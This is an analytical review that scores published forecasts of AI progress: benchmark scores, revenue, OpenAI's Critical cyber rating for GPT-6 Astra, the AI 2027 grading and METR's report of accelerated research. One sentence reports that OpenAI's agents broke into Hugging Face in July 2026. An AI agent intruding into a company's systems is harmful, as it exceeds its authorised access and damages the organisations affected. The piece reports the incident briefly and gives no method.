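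On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). It also paused any internal work on the model where the work didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

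The warning came 25 days before the confirmation and led OpenAI to restrict work on the model in the meantime. But it is hard to score as a forecast, because a company can say it can't rule something out whether it puts the chance at 5% or 95%. OpenAI had also been cautious in February, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High model for cybersecurity. To judge how well OpenAI anticipates dangerous abilities, an outsider would need to know the probabilities it assigned and how often it had worried about models that turned out to be less capable than it feared.

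In August, OpenAI also had a real example to use alongside extrapolation. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which showed what its models could do against a real company.

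## How published forecasts have turned out

Anyone can score a forecast if the forecaster published a number, a date and a way to settle the question. Developers rarely publish such forecasts for their unreleased models, so most of the record comes from outsiders who use public benchmark scores, revenue figures and estimates of compute.

### The 2021 forecasts for MATH

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by June 2025. The 2025 figure surprised Steinhardt, who had expected slower progress.

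Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, a level the forecasters had expected to take four years rather than one. Google had trained a large language model further on mathematical text, had it write out its working, and taken the most common answer from many attempts at each problem. Minerva scored about 34% with one attempt per problem, so taking the most common answer accounts for less than half of the forecast error. Few people knew in 2021 how much writing out the reasoning helps, and extending a trend line through the earlier scores would not have predicted its effect either.

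The same forecasters predicted that the best model would score 57.1% on MMLU, and it scored 67.5%. Their predictions were closer on the other two benchmarks, which tested computer vision. Progress was slightly slower than they predicted on the one that measures resistance to tampered images.

### A survey of 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts for the end of 2025 that the AI Digest collected in a survey of 421 people. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they expected far faster progress than the public did.

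The respondents' median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly good. They expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored 40.7%. On RE-Bench they expected 1.1, just above human experts, and the result was 1.13, though this covers only five of the seven tasks. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 on it, and they might have done better. The worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low. Some respondents had judged the tasks to be hard without extending the existing trend. Others thought developers would avoid reporting high scores on hacking tasks because they invite scrutiny.

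Forecasts of FrontierMath scores rose a great deal because OpenAI reported about 24% for its o3 model, when the previous best score was 2%. The median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it.

About a third of the respondents also gave 80% intervals, ranges that should contain the true value 80% of the time. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the intervals contained it. On the two questions about wider effects, revenue and public concern, the average was 65%. These averages come from hundreds of intervals but only seven outcomes, so one surprising year could have changed them considerably.

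The revenue forecast was the largest miss. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting point of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew to 4.8 times the correct starting point. Tripling from that point would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

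Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangerous abilities. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1. The medians' average score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. These questions were the most relevant to safety policy, but three are too few to judge anyone's forecasting skill.

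### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel that compares forecasts by AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events). The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores his own forecasts and the panel's.

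Todd predicted that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast for any of the three groups, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most panellists expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and Todd predicted six. Models reached three hours in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the total was $100 billion by July.

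The FrontierMath forecasts show how much the choice of trend matters. Todd, again more bullish than most of the panel, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026. The AI Digest's respondents had already predicted a higher score for the end of 2025, and models reached 94% by September 2026. Todd says he placed his forecasts about halfway between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one since, but models stayed on the faster one. He also says he was thinking in percentage points.

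The second mistake is easy to make when scores are low. Suppose a model starts at 5% and its odds of success double every three months. A forecaster who sees the score rise from 5% to 17% in the first six months, and expects the same gain in the next six, will predict about 30% at the end of the year. The actual score will be 46% then and 93% a year later.

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts were somewhat closer. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. He suggests that someone who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

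### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, included enough numbers for the group behind it, the AI Futures Project, to grade its predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the speed of real progress with the speed predicted. If the scenario has a measure reaching some level in six months and it takes nine, progress is at 67% of the predicted pace. The paper put overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace.

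The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The scenario's fictional leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors put the real lead at no more than two months.

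The overall grade depends on debatable choices. Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which was mostly on pace, so the authors averaged by category to stop compute from dominating. The plain average of the 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. On the 80% time horizon, AI systems improved at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's forecasting model, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had published, which contained an error. The measure of how much AI speeds up research did very badly, mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of 2025. In a reply to Second Thoughts, one of them says they changed their minds more about the level of the speedup than about its growth.

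Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who did the grading, later added that by July 2026 the overall pace looked more like 75% of the scenario's. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the largest AI company in the scenario earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

### A detailed model meets METR's report

The AI Futures Project also maintains a mathematical model in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models, largely because it assumed less help from AI before then. By April 2026 the forecasts were moving earlier again. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, had moved his median forecast for automated coding from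 late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The method extrapolates the doubling of the speedup minus one. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, one doubling makes them 2 times as fast and the next makes them 3 times as fast. Adding this method made the group's forecasts only slightly earlier.

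METR's figures for Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration then implied that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its old level. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) checked this against their August forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November. Even the most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. The acceleration also surprised METR's own team, thezvi reports.

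A calculation by METR's Ajeya Cotra in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) may explain why so few people expected the pace of progress to double. Progress comes partly from training compute and partly from better methods, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments is growing no faster than before, the required speedup is squared, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anyone who doubted that AI could make researchers ten times as fast by late 2026 would also have thought a doubled pace of progress unlikely.

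Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts for the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The median date in the remaining simulations was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's previous median was about 2030.

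This is weaker evidence against the August model than "less than 4%" suggests. METR's range for the AI-driven speedup goes as low as about 1.2, and outsiders can't narrow it because of the redactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much". In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that growth in compute for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. If Tadepalli is right, AI caused less of the acceleration and the August forecast missed by less.

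The revised forecast also relies on the least trustworthy part of the old model. If the authors had run 10,000 simulations, fewer than 400 would have passed the filter, all with extreme settings that nobody had been able to check against data. They looked for the reason the old model had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

### The forecasts side by side

The table also includes Pimpale and colleagues' trend-line forecast for SWE-bench Verified and Dean's forecast of the world's supply of AI chips, both from earlier sections.

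| Made | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Judgement |
| 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Judgement |
| Around the start of 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Judgement and trends |
| Same survey | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Judgement and trends |
| Same survey | OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Judgement and trends |
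| Same survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Judgement and trends |
| Same survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Judgement and trends |
| Same survey | Revenue of three developers, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Judgement and trends |
| Early 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | Trend line |
| April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Scenario |
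| April 2025 | OpenAI's revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | Scenario |
| April 2025 | World's AI chips in H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 18 million | 16 to 20 million | Chip supply |
| August 2025 or later | LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 | Judgement |
| August 2025 or later | FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Judgement |
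| August 2025 or later | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (most of the LEAP panel) | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 | Judgement |
| August 2025 or later | Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Judgement |
| August 2026 | AI-driven speedup of at least 1.7 times, November 2026 | under 4% | about 1.7, estimated | Detailed model |

Most of the errors are underestimates. All three clear overestimates concern SWE-bench Verified in 2025, so they are closer to one observation than three. The benchmark's faulty tests may have lowered scores, although Epoch AI doubts that these tests explain a ceiling of 80%.

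The tally makes forecasters look more cautious than they were, because some of the forecasts were for the end of 2026. A forecast that is too low is proven wrong as soon as models pass it, but one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the year ends. The forecasts from 2025, which can all be checked now, are more balanced between too low and too high.

Longer forecasts haven't always had larger errors. AI 2027's forecast for SWE-bench Verified, made only a few months ahead, was off by more than 10 points, while the AI Digest's respondents, forecasting a year ahead, were off by 7. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was 62 points too low, but it covered a period when scores passed through the middle of their range, where they rise fastest. Measuring how forecast length affects error would require the same people to forecast the same benchmark over several lengths of time. Steinhardt's questions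 asked for this, but in the first year Minerva scored higher than almost all the forecasts in the series.

The record also doesn't show whether knowing a developer's inputs helps. Dean's forecast from chip supply was accurate, but it was about chips, not capabilities. The AI Futures model, which includes compute and research effort, gave the reported pace a very low probability, while extending the ECI's recent trend gave nearly the right top score for September 2026. But these forecasts were about different things, and a trend line through public models would not have predicted an acceleration inside Anthropic. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted from inputs that growth in time horizons, then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of compute. METR's tasks have since become too easy to show whether that slowdown has begun. None of the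 forecasters in the table had a developer's own losses or checkpoints, so these forecasts don't test the methods that developers use.

Politics and public opinion have been harder to predict than technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario was roughly right that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and that chatbots would develop into agents, but its political and cultural predictions mostly failed. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. Of eight major predictions, three are on track, one is clearly wrong (that openly available models would fade), and four are still open or too early to grade.

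The State of AI Report, an annual review, has the longest record, with 69 year-ahead predictions on a wide range of subjects between 2018 and 2025. It counts 33 (48%) as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Its authors try to avoid obvious predictions and don't give probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the success rate reflects poor judgement or ambitious choices.

### Accurate scores and messier work

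A forecaster can predict a benchmark score correctly but misjudge what it means. The survey's forecast for RE-Bench, which is meant to track AI research, was almost exact. But Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks are clean, with quick feedback and little happening in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code.

Naam makes the strongest version of this case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that the real research tasks AI completes 80% of the time are more than 30 times shorter than extrapolations of METR's trend imply, and more than 110 times shorter than AI 2027 forecast. The gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. On this evidence, AI 2027 predicted much too rapid progress on research tasks, its main focus, even though its revenue forecasts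 were too low. Naam's comparison uses extrapolated horizons as well as measured ones, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation.

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates a much smaller gap: horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and the difference isn't growing quickly. He had forecast that horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check would be about four times longer than on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be around 20 times longer. If a model's horizon on METR's tasks is 12 hours, these ratios give about 240 hours on easily checked software and four to six hours on a typical task inside an AI company.

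Mathematics has been an exception to the idea that benchmarks overstate models' abilities. Todd had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and producing new results. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving, by December 2027, a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published what it says is a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians may take years to validate it, but by October AI had solved hundreds of less famous open problems.
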